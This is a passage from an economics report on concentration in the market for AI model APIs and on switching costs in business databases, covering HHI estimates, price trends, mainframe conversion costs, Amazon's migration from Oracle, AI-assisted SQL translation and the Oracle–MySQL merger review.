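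The HHI was far above the US threshold of 1,800 for high concentration in both years. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. That number fell from about 3.6 to about 2.5 in a year. Anthropic's growth added 1,425 points to the HHI. The total increase was smaller because Google's decline subtracted more points than OpenAI's small gain added.

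This conclusion holds whichever survey is right about the leader. If OpenAI had 56% of spending, its share alone would contribute 3,136 points.

A company may grow past that threshold by winning customers, but the merger rules would make it hard for the largest developers to buy competitors. If Anthropic bought a supplier with 1% of API spending, the HHI would rise by 2 × 55 × 1 = 110 points. That is enough for the Department of Justice to presume harm under its guidelines, if officials accept API spending as the relevant market.

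The market looks less concentrated if it is defined more broadly. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses were spending $177 billion on using AI by September 2026, including $77.3 billion on applications. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of the total, up from 50% a year earlier. If they split that 69% equally, they would contribute 1,587 points to the HHI, which is below the threshold. If they split it in the same proportions as API spending, they would contribute about 2,150. The right definition depends on whether a customer that builds its own software on an API could realistically buy a finished application instead.

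The market may have been just as concentrated in 2023, with a different leader. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of that year. Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, had another 30%. Together they contribute 2,421 points to the HHI if counted as two sellers, or 4,761 if counted as a single family of models. This estimate covers more than APIs, so it is only roughly comparable with Menlo Ventures' figures. Still, OpenAI's models went from 69% of spending on one measure to 31% on another in less than three years, which suggests that a large share is not very secure.

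### Competition on price and quality

The HHI is based on past sales, which may not reflect the alternatives now open to a buyer. To track those alternatives, the OECD identifies the cheapest model at each level of quality every month and calls the resulting curve the "AI Economic Frontier". Over about three years, the number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight. Choice behind the frontier has also grown, with the OECD counting 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024.

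Any one customer probably has fewer than eight serious options. The curve includes cheap, fairly weak models as well as expensive, powerful ones, and a developer can be on it without selling much. A company that needs the best coding agent may have only two or three candidates. The OECD still considers the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few suppliers dominate it.

The OECD's index of quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026, or roughly by half each year. Prices fell for all uses, including coding and agents. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens on Ramp fell by 21% in one month in the autumn of 2026. Some of that drop could come from customers choosing cheaper models, since the figure does not adjust for quality.

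Falling prices don't by themselves show that suppliers face strong competition, because costs may be falling faster. If the cost of running a model falls from 80 to 8 while its price falls from 100 to 20, customers pay 80% less, but the supplier's margin rises from 20% to 60% of the price. Customers' bills can also rise while the price per token falls. The OECD points out that agents use far more tokens per task than earlier tools, which may raise the effective cost of using AI.

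Demirer and colleagues found that developers that keep their models' parameters private rarely cut a model's price after its release. Weighted by use, the prices of these closed models changed in only 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Cloud companies that resell a closed model usually charge the same price as its developer. A customer therefore saves little on the listed price by shopping around for a particular version of Claude, but benefits when Anthropic or a competitor releases a better model at a similar price.

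### Fast turnover, but few suppliers for each use

Demirer and colleagues also tracked which models customers used on the aggregator OpenRouter. Anthropic, Google and xAI (the developer of Grok) each had the largest share of tokens at some point in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's reached just over 40% by midyear. None of the ten most popular models in December had been available in February.

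Some of this turnover was between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell almost as much as use of the new one rose, and competing models lost little. The top model can therefore change several times a year while its developer keeps the same customers.

OpenRouter's data probably also overstates how fast the wider market moves. Most of its customers are app developers, many at start-ups, who have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating its shares as representative of the market. Shares of tokens also differ from shares of spending. Menlo Ventures estimates that cheap open-weight models account for 19% of US companies' use but only 4% of their spending.

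Concentration on OpenRouter was high within each kind of use but much lower for all uses together. The HHI was between 3,000 and 5,000 for many uses, including programming, health and marketing. For translation it was close to 8,000, about what it would be if one supplier had 89% of the market and another had 11%.

An HHI for the whole market may overstate the choice available to a business that needs a model for one purpose. Suppose developer A supplies all the models for programming, developer B supplies all the models for translation, and the two uses are equally large. Each use has an HHI of 10,000, but the two together have an HHI of 5,000. a16z found a milder version of this pattern at large companies, where OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support and Anthropic led in software development and data analysis.

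But a high HHI for a particular use doesn't necessarily mean customers are paying too much. Translation was the most concentrated use on OpenRouter and one of the cheapest, at an average of $0.17 per million tokens sent. Translators mostly used fairly simple models, which many developers could supply, so customers would have other models to try if the leading supplier raised its price. Customers have less choice for the hardest programming tasks, because fewer models are good enough.

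### Do training costs leave room for only a few developers?

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that economies of scale push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several.

Vipra and Korinek reason that two developers with equally good models have each paid for much the same work, but the one with more customers has a lower average cost. It can also adapt the same model for many industries, so success in one makes it cheaper to enter the next. New competitors must find scarce chips, data and engineers, often at higher prices than the first developers paid. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition only among weaker models, which are cheaper to train.

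The number of developers that can survive also depends on the size of the market. Suppose each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, and customers pay $50 billion a year more than the cost of running the models. The market can support at most five developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while that surplus only doubles, it can support at most three.

When Vipra and Korinek published the first version of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, they were describing "fierce competition". Sixteen laboratories had released models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare the answers of two models. OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of winning a comparison with Google's, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought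 that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists expect this when suppliers sell nearly identical products and can win each other's customers with a slightly lower price.

Korinek and Vipra still thought rising costs might make the market more concentrated, citing an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. xAI's rapid rise showed that a newcomer could catch up, but only with enough money. Entry on OpenRouter fits their view that competition would be strongest behind the frontier. The number of developers of closed models there stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the total number of developers, most of them offering open-weight models, kept growing.

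Training costs probably don't fully explain the increase in concentration since then. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on AI grew 3.9-fold in 2025 and 5.4-fold in 2026, faster than the threefold growth in computing costs that Korinek and Vipra cited. If both estimates are roughly right, the market should have had room for more developers. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI increased their combined share of API spending from 67% to 86%.

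Another explanation is that most of the money goes to coding, for which customers want the best model they can get. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. The most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending in Kharazian's data. A model that is slightly better at coding could therefore earn much more revenue.

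If this is right, shares could change again quickly. Google's share of API spending fell by more than half in a year. The proportion of Ramp's customers paying SpaceX's AI division rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month, and Kharazian expects the division to put pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. The division is still far behind both companies, and a count of customers doesn't show how much they spend. Its rise is also consistent with Korinek and Vipra's argument about costs, because it has far more computing power than most newcomers could afford.

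## Why was it costly to leave a database supplier?

A large market share gives a supplier less power if its customers can easily leave. Business databases are a common example of a product that is hard to switch away from, even though IBM, Microsoft and Oracle have long competed fiercely to sell them.

A database stores a company's records and lets other programs read and change them. Most business databases are relational, meaning they keep records in tables, such as one for customers and one for payments, and link the tables on request. Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed this design in 1970. Its main advantage is that each fact needs to be stored in only one place. If a customer moves, a clerk changes the address once, and the billing, delivery and marketing software all use the new one.

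A database is hard to replace because other software depends on it. A company can change its marketing software without touching billing or delivery, but if it changes the database, it has to check all three, because any of them may fail if the new product handles a request differently. Kretschmer (2005) found in *Competing Technologies in the Database Management Systems Market* that almost 90% of the British workplaces in a large commercial dataset used at least one database by 2004.

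### What ties a company to its database

Stored data is the most obvious thing tying a company to its database supplier, but often not the strongest. A company can usually copy its tables from one product to another after converting dates, numbers and text to the new formats. It can't stop taking orders during the move, so engineers copy the old records first, keep sending new changes to the copy, and switch over once the two match. Tools can do much of this work. Amazon (2016) announced that one such service was available to all its cloud customers, after test users had moved more than 1,000 databases with it.

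The programs that use the data are harder to move. They send their requests in SQL, a language that nearly all relational databases support. But each supplier has added its own commands, which may not work on other databases. Programmers use these commands because they are convenient or fast, and the customer's software gradually comes to depend on them.

Companies keep some of their program code inside the database. A bank might use a "stored procedure" to calculate interest on every account at the end of the month without sending millions of records across the network. Such procedures contain loops, conditions and instructions for handling errors. Oracle and Microsoft each have their own language for them, so moving a procedure from one database to the other is more like rewriting a program than translating a query.

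Staff skills also made it hard to leave a supplier, because administrators spend years learning how to tune, back up and repair one product. Kretschmer found that Oracle's databases were more common at sites with more IT staff, which fits the view that running them takes specialist knowledge. Microsoft offered a free, limited edition of its SQL Server database, so customers could learn the basics before paying. This made the product less risky to try, but the skills they gained were partly specific to Microsoft.

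Applications from other companies can make it impossible to change databases. A firm that sells accounting software supports it only on the databases it has tested. The customer can't rewrite the software, because it doesn't own the code. Cintra, a consultancy that helps companies leave Oracle, admits that there are "no easy solutions" for customers whose application supplier supports no other database.

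Licences also made it expensive to leave. Database suppliers traditionally charged a large sum for the right to use a product indefinitely, then a yearly fee for support and updates. If a licence cost $1 million and support cost $200,000 a year, and a rival offered the same terms, an existing customer would pay $1 million over the next five years to stay and $2 million to move, not counting engineering work. The current supplier could nearly double its support fee and still be cheaper than the rival.

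The theory of switching costs predicts that a rival will offer new customers a discount. Oracle did something like this in the early 2000s to win small and medium-sized businesses from Microsoft. According to Kretschmer, it priced one edition of its database the same as a basic edition of SQL Server.

### Why a common language was not enough

A small example shows how two products can share a language and still not be interchangeable. A company has two customers, Acme and Brown. Acme has made two payments of 50 and Brown has paid nothing. There is also a payment of 20 with a customer number that matches nobody. The following query lists every customer and every payment, with a blank where there is no match:

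```sql
SELECT c.name, p.amount
FROM customers c FULL OUTER JOIN payments p
  ON c.id = p.customer_id;
```

PostgreSQL, an open-source database, returns four rows, and the payments add up to 120. MySQL, another open-source database, rejects the query because it has no FULL OUTER JOIN command.

A programmer can get around this by listing all customers with any payments they made, listing all payments with any customers they match, and combining the two lists. SQL's UNION command combines them but removes duplicate rows, so Acme's two payments of 50 become one and the total falls to 70. UNION ALL keeps every row, so each of Acme's payments is counted twice and the total rises to 220. To get 120, the programmer must use UNION ALL and restrict the second list to payments that match no customer.

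Both wrong versions are valid SQL and run without an error message. The company would find the mistake only by comparing the results with those of the old database, or when its accounts failed to balance.

*RISE* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure with a 42-line query. Two established translation tools could not handle its FULL OUTER JOIN. A third, SQLGlot, produced a query that ran but gave the wrong result because it used UNION ALL instead of UNION. SQLGlot has about 1,900 lines of code just for translating from MySQL to PostgreSQL, two of the more than 50 widely used relational databases.

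ODBC and JDBC, two standard interfaces that database suppliers came to support, had the same limitation. They let an application connect to different companies' databases, but a new database may still be unable to process the application's requests, or may process them differently.

Customers can make leaving easier by using only commands that work the same way in every database. Greenstein (1997), in *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors*, argues that buyers of mainframes, the large central computers that many organisations relied on, partly chose how locked in they were through everyday programming decisions. The same reasoning applies to databases. But portable code can be slower or longer, and a company faces those drawbacks immediately, while it benefits only if it later leaves or credibly threatens to.

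### What it cost federal agencies to change computers

Some of the most detailed figures on switching costs come from the US government's purchases of mainframes in the 1970s. An agency that changed mainframe supplier had to convert the programs that ran on the old system, much as a company that changes database supplier does. But the agency also had to install new machinery, which a company that changes only its database may not need.

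GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six purchases in which an agency replaced a computer with one from another manufacturer (GAO, 1980). When the agencies compared bids, they allowed about $6 million for conversion. Conversion actually cost more than $56 million, including estimates for unfinished work. The table adds up the auditors' figures by type of cost.

| Cost | What agencies allowed for | Actual or latest estimate | Share of actual total |
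|---|---|---|---|
| Converting software | $2.1 million | $24.1 million | 43% |
| Running old and new computers together | $0.1 million | $20.0 million | 36% |
| Preparing the site and installing equipment | $2.5 million | $6.7 million | 12% |
| Training | $1.2 million | $5.4 million | 10% |
| Total | $6.0 million | $56.2 million | 100% |

Five of the six agencies made no allowance for running two systems at once, and the sixth allowed too little. Delays in converting software prolonged the overlap, because the old computer had to stay until the work was done. The Veterans Administration expected to convert 260 programs in 12 months, but it took 26 months. During that time Congress changed the law on benefits, so programmers had to update both the old and new versions.

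Estimates of software conversion costs were poor partly because they came from unrepresentative samples. A contractor for the Department of Energy looked at 18 of about 1,000 programs and put the cost at $366,424. Two years later its estimate was $3.4 million. GAO thought the 18 programs were simpler and better documented than the rest.

Even so, switching was sometimes the right decision. After correcting the figures, GAO found that the old supplier should have won two of the six purchases. In a third purchase, the new supplier was still cheaper. In the other three, the old supplier had not bid, no longer made computers or had been disqualified. GAO estimated that better decisions would have saved $5.1 million, less than a tenth of the total conversion cost.

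### Did switching costs decide who won?

The six cases show that leaving a supplier can be costly, but not how often the cost keeps buyers from leaving. *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (Greenstein, 1990; published in a journal in 1993) studied this question using more than 550 federal mainframe purchases from 1972 to 1983. Before its purchase, each office in the sample had computers from no more than one supplier.

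In Greenstein's model, each of the five largest suppliers has a score *u* that depends on whether the office already has any of that supplier's computers, how much the office has invested in them, and what the office needs. A supplier's chance of winning is e^*u* divided by the sum of e^*u* for all five. For suppliers other than IBM, already having a computer in the office raised the score by more than 2. If the five scores were otherwise equal, adding 2 to one would raise that supplier's chance from 20% to about 65%.

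The amount an office had already invested made little consistent difference. This fits better with the idea that most switching costs came from one-time work, such as setting up an operating system and training staff, than with the idea that each additional purchase increases lock-in.

IBM seemed to be an exception, because federal offices with IBM computers often bought their next one elsewhere, while surveys of private companies at the time found that about 90% of IBM's customers stayed with it. Greenstein found that IBM's own products explained much of this, although some people blamed a powerful congressman who was thought to favour IBM's competitors. Many offices had old computers from IBM's 1400 series, which had few compatible successors. Offices with the newer System/360 or 370, which did have compatible successors, stayed with IBM about as often as other offices stayed with their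 suppliers.

Customers were therefore tied more to a family of compatible products than to the company that made it. If a supplier drops compatibility with its old product, customers have to do conversion work whether they stay or leave, so they may as well consider the supplier's rivals.

Like most such research, Greenstein's study uses buyers' reluctance to move as evidence of switching costs, but some offices may have stayed because they were satisfied. Federal buying rules also complicate the comparison with private companies, since officials often gave little weight to conversion costs in order to encourage competition. Greenstein later concluded in *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors* (1995) that lock-in had mattered in several well-documented cases, but that it was unclear whether it had mattered widely.

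Companies can also be slow to switch for reasons that have little to do with the supplier. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) studied why companies took so long to move from mainframes to networks of smaller computers, using data on more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States. They rejected supplier lock-in as an explanation and attributed the delay to the costs of working out how to use the new technology and reorganising work around it. A company would face these costs even if it bought the new system from its old supplier.

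### Evidence from databases themselves

Kretschmer studied databases directly in a preliminary working paper, using surveys of British workplaces that Harte-Hanks conducted from 2000 to 2004. Harte-Hanks sold the data to IT suppliers looking for customers. Kretschmer examined which workplaces started using a new database and whether they already had enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which handles accounts, orders and stock in one system and relies on a database.

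Workplaces with ERP software from suppliers other than SAP, the market leader, adopted new databases at a rate 38% to 55% lower than workplaces without it, depending on the database. For SAP's customers, the estimated rates were also lower, but mostly less certain. Kretschmer attributes this to the great expense of adapting ERP software and the database to each other, which companies don't want to repeat. This supports the view that the software on top of a database is a large part of why companies keep it. But companies with ERP software may also have already had a database that suited them, and so had less need of another.

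Workplaces rarely replaced their databases completely. In roughly 28,900 yearly observations, Kretschmer counted 359 cases in which a workplace abandoned its old databases for another one. More than half of these moves were to Microsoft Access, a simple program that came with a version of Microsoft Office, and 119 were to SQL Server. Only 39 were to Oracle and 14 to IBM. Companies seldom run their most important systems on Access, so the number that moved such systems was probably even smaller.

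Adding a second database was much more common. Among workplaces that used databases, the share with more than one product rose from 36% to 54% in four years. A second database let a company try a new supplier for a new workload without moving its old ones. Some companies also wanted the bargaining power. An analyst told E-Commerce Times that many clients thought it important to have alternatives to Oracle when they negotiated.

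Such a threat is most convincing for applications that the customer has not yet built. A customer can easily put its next application on SQL Server instead of Oracle, but its ten-year-old payroll system is no easier to move than before. An established supplier can therefore lose much of the new business while still earning money from the old.

### Amazon's departure from Oracle

Amazon's consumer business is a well-known example of a large customer that did leave its supplier. In October 2019, Barr announced in *Amazon Completes Migration of 75PB* that the business had turned off its final Oracle database. Tech Monitor reported that more than 100 teams had moved 75 petabytes of data from nearly 7,500 databases. The teams ran services such as Alexa, Prime Video, Kindle and payments.

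Amazon took several years to move its databases from Oracle to AWS, according to TechTarget's *Amazon wraps Oracle to AWS migration, looks to poach workloads*. Fourteen months before the migration ended, Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison mocked Amazon for still using Oracle after having had ten years to leave. Amazon had thousands of engineers, sold its own databases and disliked paying a competitor. Leaving would probably be harder for a company with fewer engineers, although it would also have fewer databases to move.

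Individual teams could move faster. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes one that finished in six months with only an hour of downtime. A migration tool kept copying changes from the old database to the new one until the final switch. AWS separately describes another team that first measured how quickly the new database responded to its applications, then tested a way to check the copied data and a plan for going back if something went wrong. Much of the work was testing, which a company has to do even if the copying is automatic.

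SiliconANGLE (2019) reported Amazon's claim that after its teams moved to Amazon products such as Aurora and DynamoDB, its database costs fell by 60%, latency by 40%, and administrative work by 70%. Amazon sells these products, and SiliconANGLE noted that it was probably eager to show them off.

The 60% saving may also be more than another customer could expect. When Amazon's shops use Amazon's databases, any profit on the service stays within the group, but an outside customer pays that profit as part of the price. The saving must also cover the cost of moving. If a company spends $10 million a year on databases and a migration costs $30 million, a 60% saving pays for the move in five years and a 30% saving pays for it in ten.

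Barr's announcement, quoted in DT Next's *Amazon's consumer business fully sheds Oracle, moves on AWS*, also said that Amazon had not moved some applications from other companies that were "tightly bound to Oracle". Amazon could rewrite thousands of its own systems, but other companies' software still kept it from leaving Oracle completely. This exception is better evidence than the claimed savings, because Amazon had every reason to present its exit as complete.

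Amazon has since found a way to earn money from customers who stay with Oracle. According to Amazon's announcement, it has offered Oracle's database in its own data centres since July 2025, on equipment from Oracle's cloud. Customers can therefore move their work to Amazon's cloud without leaving Oracle.

### Can AI make it cheaper to leave?

Amazon finished its move before language models were much use for programming. The Information reports that Databricks and Snowflake, which both sell cloud databases, have now launched AI services that help customers leave older products from companies such as Oracle, Microsoft and Teradata. Earlier tools followed fixed rules. Arsalan Tavakoli, a co-founder of Databricks, told The Information that AI models can translate between dialects, so that old code runs on the new product, and that employees can keep using the commands they know. If so, the tools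 reduce how much employees have to learn as well as the technical work of switching. But Tavakoli is selling the new database, and the article gives no figures for savings.

In an independent test of accuracy, Xie and colleagues had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, translate 99 complex queries and 44 stored procedures. They ran the old and new versions, compared the results, and checked by hand whether the two meant the same thing. With a simple request, GPT-4o got 76% right and DeepSeek-V3 got 71%. When the models also received error messages and a summary of the features that needed translating, they reached 87% and 83%.

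Many of the remaining errors were hard to spot. Of GPT-4o's 19 failures with this extra help, 12 were translations that ran but did not mean the same as the original. Some errors were in parts of a query that needed no translation. For example, a model might drop one of the columns used to group the results.

Xie and colleagues' system, RISE, avoids this by giving the model less to change. It first removes the parts of the query unrelated to the difference between dialects, which can reduce 42 lines to two. The model translates the shortened query, and RISE turns the change into a rule and applies it to the original. RISE translated 97 of the 99 queries and all 44 procedures correctly. Current models are much stronger than the two in the test, so simply asking a model for a translation would probably also work better today.

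Other migrations may be less successful. The test translated queries from PostgreSQL to MySQL and procedures from PostgreSQL to Oracle, so it did not cover leaving Oracle. The programs were also standard test material, like the sample that misled the Department of Energy's contractor. A company's own code may be decades old and undocumented, with nobody left who remembers what it should do. At 98% accuracy, a company with 5,000 queries would have about 100 wrong translations to find.

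Cheaper translation would directly reduce only part of the cost of migration. Xie and colleagues cite an estimate that translating SQL takes up 20–40% of migration budgets. If that is right, free and perfect translation would cut the total by at most 40%, unless it also made other work quicker. GAO's mainframe figures suggest that it could. With the proportions in those six purchases, the total would fall by 32% if AI cut the cost of converting software by three quarters. If the agencies also needed to run both computers for only a quarter of the time, and that cost fell in proportion, the total would fall by 59%.

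These are illustrations rather than measurements. AI probably already lowers the cost of converting code, but there is little public evidence on how much less companies pay for a complete migration. Translating code also doesn't help when an application's maker supports only Oracle, and it doesn't lower the price of a new licence.

Databricks and Snowflake have good reason to build tools that help customers move to their platforms, but little reason to build equally good tools for leaving. However, a general-purpose model can translate code in either direction, so a customer that later wants to leave does not need the supplier's help.

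## Did independent database companies survive?

Switching costs did not keep new companies out of the database market. Start-ups have entered it in every decade since the 1970s, and one of them, Oracle, became the largest supplier. But many companies that did well for a time later sold themselves to bigger ones, and others closed, though several of their products survived.

### How Oracle got ahead of IBM

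IBM invented the relational database but was not the first to sell one. After Edgar Codd's 1970 proposal, IBM researchers built a prototype called System R and published papers on how it worked. IBM was slow to turn the prototype into a product, partly because it already earned good money from IMS, an older kind of database that many of its largest customers used.

Larry Ellison, Bob Miner and Ed Oates read the IBM papers. In 1977 they founded the company that became Oracle, and in 1979 they began selling a relational database. IBM released its first relational database in 1981 and DB2, its main product for mainframes, in 1983.

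Oracle used SQL, the query language that IBM had published, which made its database an easier choice for buyers who expected IBM to set the standard. The database first ran on minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes. Oracle then rewrote it to run on many manufacturers' machines. Customers could then replace their computers and keep their database, so they depended on Oracle instead of their hardware suppliers.

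The company nearly failed. In 1990, after its salespeople had booked revenue too early, it reported its first quarterly loss and laid off about 400 people.

### What happened to Oracle's early rivals

Many of Oracle's competitors came from Ingres, a database that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed in the 1970s, partly with public money. The researchers supplied the code cheaply, under a licence that let companies build it into their own products. *Case No COMP/M.5529* (2010), the European Commission's decision on Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems, traces this history.

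In 1980 a company later named Ingres Corporation began selling a commercial version of the Ingres database. It used a query language called QUEL, and added IBM's language, SQL, only after SQL had become the likely standard. The software company ASK bought Ingres in 1990, and Computer Associates bought ASK in 1994. Little of the Ingres business remained by the time Computer Associates spun it off in 2005. In 2006 Ingres released its code for free, which one small competitor described to the European Commission as "a desperation move". Its database revenue in 2007 was $28 million, about 0.15% of the market.

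Informix, founded in 1980, sold databases for small computers running the Unix operating system and had become one of Oracle's strongest competitors by the mid-1990s. In 1997 it admitted that it had overstated its revenue, and its former chief executive later went to prison for fraud. IBM bought the database business in 2001 for $1 billion.

Sybase, founded in 1984, was for a long time Oracle's main competitor. Its database suited offices where many desktop computers shared a central server, and it sold well to banks. Microsoft had no such product, so the two companies worked together on a version for OS/2, an operating system Microsoft was then developing with IBM. Microsoft later built its own SQL Server from code it licensed from Sybase. By 2008 Microsoft had between 16% and 20% of database revenue and Sybase had less than 5%. SAP, the German maker of business applications, bought Sybase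 in 2010 for $5.8 billion.

Sybase's partnership with Microsoft gave it access to Microsoft's customers, but also helped Microsoft to replace it. Sybase made other mistakes in the 1990s, so the licence may not have been decisive. Microsoft would probably have entered the market anyway, though writing a database from scratch would have taken longer.

Teradata did better. Founded in 1979, it split the analysis of very large databases across many processors working at once. The computer maker NCR bought it in 1991 and spun it off in 2007. Teradata is still in business, and Gartner's *Critical Capabilities Abstract* (2025) lists it among the analytical cloud database suppliers that the research firm assessed. But its revenue fell from about $2.7 billion in 2014 to $1.75 billion in 2024.

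A takeover is not always a failure. The owners of Sybase and Informix received large sums, and their customers could keep using the products. Informix still ranked 38th in popularity in *DB-Engines ranking March 2026* (zatoima, 2026), a copy of a ranking based on web searches, online discussion and job advertisements. Switching costs help to explain this, since lock-in can keep a declining product in use, and profitable for its new owner, long after it stops attracting new customers. The European Commission found, for example, that Ingres got most of its revenue from customers it had gained over 25 years.

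### How Oracle became the supplier that others feared

By 2007 Oracle earned more from existing customers than from new sales. Oracle differed from its two main competitors, according to figures in the European Commission's decision.

| Supplier | Database revenue, 2007 | From new licences | From maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $8.3 billion | 42% | 58% |
| IBM | $4.0 billion | 69% | 31% |
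| Microsoft | $3.5 billion | 77% | 23% |

Oracle's revenue from maintenance, the yearly support fee, was $4.9 billion, more than the whole database business of either competitor. The fee was typically 22% of the licence price. Oracle's top edition had a list price of $47,500 per processor, so maintenance came to $10,450 a year, and after five years a customer had paid more for maintenance than for the licence. Oracle reported that substantially all its customers renewed.

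The telephone company Verizon told the Commission that it had usually paid more for maintenance than for the licence. Lufthansa expected support costs to grow "year by year". Two complainants, one of them Microsoft, put Oracle's gross margin on database support at around 90%. These witnesses had reasons to complain, since the Commission was asking them about a merger that would make Oracle larger. But the revenue figures, which come from a market research firm, are consistent with their complaints.

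Oracle charged some customers much less than others. It sold editions for $5,800, $17,500 and $47,500 per processor, and gave away a fourth, all built from the same code. The cheaper editions had limits on their features or on the size of computer they could run on. Small customers with simple needs could easily choose another product, so Oracle offered them low prices. Banks and airlines that needed the advanced features had fewer alternatives and paid about eight times as much as buyers of the cheapest paid edition.

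Oracle also bought companies that sold software for use with databases, including PeopleSoft in 2005 and Siebel in 2006. This put it in direct competition with SAP, many of whose customers ran SAP's applications on Oracle's databases. SAP had already looked for a cheaper alternative. In 2003 it signed an agreement under which the makers of MySQL, a free database, would improve MySQL in 12 steps until it could run SAP's software. Six years later, MySQL was still not approved for use with SAP's main applications or those of its large competitors.

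Customers had reasons to stay with Oracle besides the cost of leaving. Renault and the Royal Bank of Scotland told the Commission that they valued the assurance of support from a large supplier. A new company could not quickly offer this, however good its software was.

### Why did the European Commission let Oracle buy MySQL?

In April 2009 Oracle agreed to buy Sun for about $7.4 billion. Sun mostly made computers, but in 2008 it had paid about $1 billion for MySQL AB, the Swedish company that developed the MySQL database. MySQL had been available since 1996, and web developers had adopted it because it was free, easy to install and fast at retrieving data.

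MySQL AB licensed the same code in two ways. Anyone could use it for free under the General Public License (GPL), which requires people who distribute modified versions to publish their changes. Companies that wanted to put MySQL inside a product without publishing their own code bought a commercial licence. Only the copyright owner could sell these licences, so control of the company mattered even though the code was free.

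The European Commission's decision gives two research firms' estimates of each supplier's share of database revenue in 2008.

| Supplier | Gartner | IDC |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 48.9% | 43.5% |
| IBM | 21.9% | 21.7% |
| Microsoft | 16.6% | 19.5% |
| Sun (MySQL) | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The three largest suppliers contribute 3,146 points to the HHI on Gartner's figures and 2,743 on IDC's, so the database market was about as concentrated as business spending on AI model APIs in 2025. Oracle calculated that buying MySQL would raise the HHI by only 27 points, to about 2,809. The Commission seldom objects when the increase is below 150 points.

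The Commission opened an in-depth investigation anyway, because revenue is a poor measure of a product that most people use for free. Sun estimated that MySQL had 11 million active installations. In a 2009 survey of developers and IT managers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 45.6% named MySQL among the databases they had used most often, against 48.3% for Microsoft's SQL Server and 25.7% for Oracle. MySQL led in companies with fewer than 100 employees. If MySQL kept improving, larger companies might use it to avoid paying Oracle, and Oracle would have reason to prevent that.

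Oracle replied that the two databases served different needs, and that it could not suppress code that anyone was free to copy. The Commission accepted only part of this. A company could start a fork, a separately developed copy, but could not sell commercial licences and would need years to build a reputation and a worldwide support service. Monty Program, which MySQL founder Monty Widenius had set up to develop a fork called MariaDB, had 15 employees, whereas MySQL AB had almost 400 when Sun bought it.

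MySQL relied on separate "storage engines" to write data to disk, and Oracle already owned InnoDB, the most popular one for business transactions, having bought its Finnish maker in 2005. Oracle kept InnoDB available for free, but its internal documents showed plans to put most new features in closed-source versions.

On December 14, 2009, Oracle publicly promised that for five years it would keep releasing improved free versions of MySQL, let other companies' storage engines connect to it, and not make customers buy support along with a commercial licence. It also promised to spend more on MySQL's development in each of the next three years than the $24 million Sun had spent in its latest year. Only the promises to makers of storage engines became legally binding, through letters to eight companies. The European Commission relied on Oracle's reputation for the other promises, reasoning that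 if Oracle neglected MySQL, its developers and users would leave for a fork or a different database.

The most likely alternative was PostgreSQL, a free database that had also begun at Berkeley, as a mid-1980s successor to Ingres. Most of the customers and competitors who gave the Commission their opinion thought PostgreSQL could replace MySQL as a competitive force, though many expected that to take several years. EnterpriseDB, which sells products based on PostgreSQL, estimated two to four years.

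The Commission approved the purchase without conditions on January 21, 2010. It left open how much MySQL restrained Oracle's prices, because it found that Oracle was unlikely to be able or willing to remove that restraint. Widenius appealed the decision that July (Lofaro, 2010, *A few thoughts on Oracle’s Sun takeover and Widenius appeal*).

The prediction about PostgreSQL came true, but slowly. In the 2009 survey, only 12.5% of respondents named it. It was the most admired database in Stack Overflow's developer survey, *Databases* (2026). It has nearly caught up with SQL Server in popularity, scoring 687 points against 698 in HelloGitHub's *July 2026 Database Ranking* (2026), another copy of the DB-Engines list. MySQL remained free after Oracle's promises expired and was second on that list with 846 points, though it might have become a stronger competitor under another owner.

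Unlike MySQL, PostgreSQL had no single owner, so nobody could buy it. Its licence lets anyone use the code in a commercial product and keep their changes secret. In 2007 the head of EnterpriseDB complained that this gave a company "no commercial protection whatsoever". But the licence also let others continue with the same code when one PostgreSQL company failed or was sold.

### Selling databases on rented computers

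The Commission's decision describes how Amazon had begun to offer the free version of MySQL as a cloud service without paying Sun. This kind of unpaid use by cloud providers later became a problem for most independent database companies. The Commission doubted that Amazon could continue without Sun's free updates, but thought Amazon might develop its own fork if the updates stopped.

Hosting was a good business because it saved customers the work of installing, backing up and repairing a database. Cloud companies could host free software written by others or products of their own. Amazon entered the market for data analysis in 2012 with Redshift, which it built on technology licensed from the start-up ParAccel. ParAccel sold itself to the owner of Ingres the next year, while Redshift became one of the best-known products of its kind. Microsoft had entered the database market in much the same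 way, using Sybase's code.

Snowflake, founded in 2012 by two former Oracle engineers and another database specialist, competes with Amazon's Redshift while renting computers from Amazon. In most earlier systems for analysis, the same machines stored and processed the data, so a customer that needed more speed also had to buy more storage. Snowflake keeps the data separately, in a cloud company's cheap storage, and starts processors only when somebody runs a query. A retailer can use 20 servers for an hour to prepare its monthly accounts, then switch them off and pay only for storage.

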